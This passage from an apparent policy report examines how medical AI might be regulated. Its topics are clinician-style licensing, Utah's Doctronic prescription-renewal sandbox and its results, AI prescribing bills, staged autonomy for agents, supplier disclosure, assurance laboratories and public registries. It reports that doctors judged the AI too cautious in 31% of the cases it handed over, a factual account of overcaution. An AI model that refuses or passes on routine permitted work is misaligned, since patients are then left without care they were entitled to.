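Updates also make it harder to license a model the way doctors are licensed, because the supplier may replace the model several times before the licence comes up for renewal. The licence would need to name the version and require new tests after a major change.

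Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, call licensing "a clever thought experiment" that could replace or complement FDA clearance. Licensing makes more sense as a complement, because the FDA's competency approach already borrows tests and supervised practice from medical training and needs no new agency.

### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

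Doctronic runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service. Utah lets only licensed professionals prescribe, so the company applied to the state's "regulatory sandbox", which waives particular rules for a limited time. The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The state promises not to act against the company for unlicensed practice, or against doctors merely because their names appear on prescription renewals. The agreement doesn't waive federal law, privacy law or an injured patient's right to sue.

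A patient proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle, and the software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in health. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The pharmacist sees that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The software can't start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The original list had 192 drugs, including blood thinners, antidepressants and contraceptives.

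Human review decreases in three phases:

- **First 250 patients:** a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Next 1,000 patients:** a doctor checks every renewal afterwards.
- **After that:** doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes these numbers as applying to each group of medicines, which would be much stricter than the agreement's wording. If doctors found no serious errors in 1,250 renewals, the true rate could still be about 0.24%. At that rate, there would be about 72 serious errors in 30,000 renewals. The founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the service in its first year.

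Nonalgorithmic cites figures Doctronic reported to the state showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises the results the state published for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91%. A second doctor reviewed the rest, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. The company cites the 97% as agreement with doctors, but that figure includes cases in which the first doctor wanted more information. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. When the AI passed a case to a doctor for clinical reasons, the doctor thought it had been too cautious 31% of the time.

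Doctronic reports no adverse events, but this is weak evidence about the AI acting alone because a doctor had to approve every renewal for at least the first seven months. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and that an outside team had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse.

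Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that members first learned of it from the news. His main clinical objection was that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that patients' conditions have often changed after six months (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The American Medical Association raised similar concerns.

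The Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and said that medical professionals had vetted the plan (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). This answers the objection only for the first phase. The state has since removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, also lists outside validation of the company's data and better access to patients' health records. These changes are sensible, but Eric Bressman, who proposed licensing, is right that the state should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

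The FDA's position is unclear. Doctronic regards its service as medical practice, which states regulate. Its executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Software that decides whether a patient should keep taking a drug looks a lot like a medical device, and a state can't waive federal device law. Michelle Mello of Stanford said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for the AI.

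Utah is nevertheless going further. In October 2026 it allowed Nolla Health's AI to write first prescriptions for acne under physician oversight (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). This is a bigger step than renewing a prescription, because no doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

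### Bills that would let AI prescribe

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe if both the state and the FDA had authorised it. Penn LDI noted that the bill hadn't left committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Requiring both authorisations would settle the dispute over whether Doctronic needs FDA authorisation, but would leave open how much evidence each regulator should require.

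Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. The institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) separates informational from autonomous services and sets up a board of technologists and clinicians. It would require a two-thirds vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from a conservative group of state legislators, doesn't cover software that only advises a clinician who makes the final decision.

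Cicero's health policy director, Adam Meier, attributes the opposition mainly to doctors' economic fears. Professions do protect their incomes, but Smith's point about blood thinners is about patients bleeding. The two-thirds rule is a serious flaw because a bare majority of the board couldn't restrict a service after patients had been harmed.

### Rules for agents

An agent that can order tests, read the results and adjust treatment has no single intended use, so its maker would struggle to describe it in a device application. Freyer, Gilbert and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that existing device rules don't fit such systems. Their short-term options include enforcement discretion for some agents. They also propose voluntary alternative pathways, in which a regulator relies more on data from real use and can move a product back to the ordinary route if it performs badly.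 In the longer term, an agent might be given autonomy in stages, as a doctor in training is.

Gilbert has also called for enforcement against unsafe medical chatbots. The positions are compatible, because few companies will use a flexible route if they can sell without approval. Early patients would bear the risk, as with the FDA's idea of accepting less evidence before sale. Staged autonomy limits that risk only if someone decides beforehand which results would stop the agent from advancing. Utah's agreement lists measures, such as whether the agent agrees with doctors, but sets no pass mark.

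### Duties on foundation model developers

Hospitals and device makers often can't find out what a supplier has changed in a foundation model. The EU already requires suppliers of general-purpose models to disclose information, while the FDA's suggested master files would be voluntary. A 2026 White House order plans for voluntary federal review of some powerful models before release, but Bergman told Penn LDI that this is the wrong level of review for medicine because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer."

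Bergman is right that testing a model on its own can't show whether a symptom chatbot is safe. But only the supplier knows when it will replace the model, or which medical failures its own tests have found. A narrow duty could require suppliers to announce changes in advance, keep the old version available for a fixed period and list known medical failures. Announcing a change reveals few trade secrets, and suppliers could give a regulator the more sensitive details in confidence. Keeping old versions running would cost money, so the period would have to be limited.

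### Testing laboratories and a public registry

Many clinics can't afford to test a model properly. In 2024, a *JAMA* paper by Nigam Shah and colleagues proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories", and CHAI began working to certify them. If a laboratory did the 250-hour review of 3,000 notes once for 100 clinics, each clinic's share would be two and a half hours.

Critics in Congress objected that large technology companies and health systems would be judging their smaller competitors. Even a laboratory with no competing product can be compromised if the makers it assesses pay it. Europe's notified bodies depend on such fees, and one of them certified the French company PIP while it was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. A common fund that assigned products to laboratories would weaken the link between a maker's payment and its product's test result. Stanford Law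 School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* describes a related call for public funding mechanisms and a shared data environment. Clinics would still need a small local test, because their patients may differ from the laboratory's.

Nobody knows which hospitals are using which model, a gap that a public registry would address. If an update made an AI scribe drop allergies from notes, a registry that listed each hospital's products and versions would show which other hospitals to warn. US federal agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, already publish inventories of their AI uses. The Netherlands has a public register of government algorithms.

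These registers show that publication is feasible, but not that it makes care safer. Entries go out of date quickly when suppliers update models every few months, and small clinics would find the paperwork a burden. Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because naming a product and its version doesn't reveal how it works. Suppliers could keep the entries up to date, since they know which version each customer has.

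### The case for fewer premarket rules

Delay can harm patients too. Someone who can't get an appointment may go without care while a regulator reviews software that could have helped. Doctronic's proposal to Utah notes that all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas.

The best evidence on delay comes from older kinds of device. *Regulating the Innovators*, by the economist Parker Rogers, found that when the FDA moved whole types of device into lower risk classes, there were more and better new products, more companies and lower prices, with no measurable rise in serious injuries or deaths from defective devices. Ariel Stern, one of Bressman's co-authors, found in 2017 that the first maker of a new kind of high-risk device waited about seven months longer for approval than the next maker.

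These findings may not apply to language models. Rogers suggests that makers took more care because deregulation exposed them to more lawsuits. The threat of lawsuits works when an injured patient can trace the harm to the product, but a language model's mistake often looks like the doctor's.

There is much less evidence that premarket rules are delaying useful language models now. Scribes spread to most Epic hospitals without premarket review, and the FDA cleared UpDoc in 85 days. AMIA (2026), the US association for medical informatics, lists the main barriers to adoption as poor access to representative data, weak infrastructure, unclear financial returns, unprepared staff and weak governance, and doesn't include premarket rules. Those rules probably matter most for products that treat patients directly, with no clinician there to catch mistakes. Woebot was one such product, and its founder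 blamed the FDA's requirements for its closure.

Some supporters of autonomous AI argue that clinicians' involvement makes the results worse. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, which the investment firm Khosla Ventures has republished, predicts that AI alone will do better at cognitive tasks than doctors using AI. In the study by Wu and colleagues, however, combining the doctors' work with all of the model's suggestions would have produced the best plans.

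### What would change for the symptom chatbot

The proposals would affect the example hospital's symptom chatbot, use (d), very differently:

| Proposal | What would change | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician-style licence | The chatbot would work under supervision before it advised patients alone | Whether the licence survived a new model version |
| State sandbox | The state could waive its licensing rules while doctors checked early cases | Whether the FDA would object |
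| AI prescribing bill | Nothing, unless the chatbot prescribed | How well it recognised emergencies |
| Route for agents | It could gain autonomy in stages as results came in | Which results would be good enough |
| Duties on model developers | The hospital would hear of model changes in advance | Whether the advice was sound |
| Testing laboratory | The hospital could see an independent rate of missed emergencies before buying | How its own patients described their symptoms |
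| Public registry | Other hospitals with the same version could learn of a fault | Any minimum standard |
| Fewer premarket rules | The hospital might launch sooner | Almost everything, unless the hospital tested it |

Suppose a supplier's update makes a hospital's chatbot more likely to tell people with chest pain to stay at home. A two-year licence wouldn't help unless the update triggered a new test. Advance notice would help only if the hospital had a set of chest pain cases ready to rerun. A registry would help only hospitals that encountered the fault after the first one had. Advance notice and a test set could catch the fault before any patient saw it, and would cost far less than a national licensing system.

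Most of these proposals would not apply to ChatGPT and similar products as long as their makers claimed no medical purpose. If licensing made hospital chatbots slow or expensive to deploy, some patients would instead ask a general-purpose chatbot about symptoms such as chest pain.
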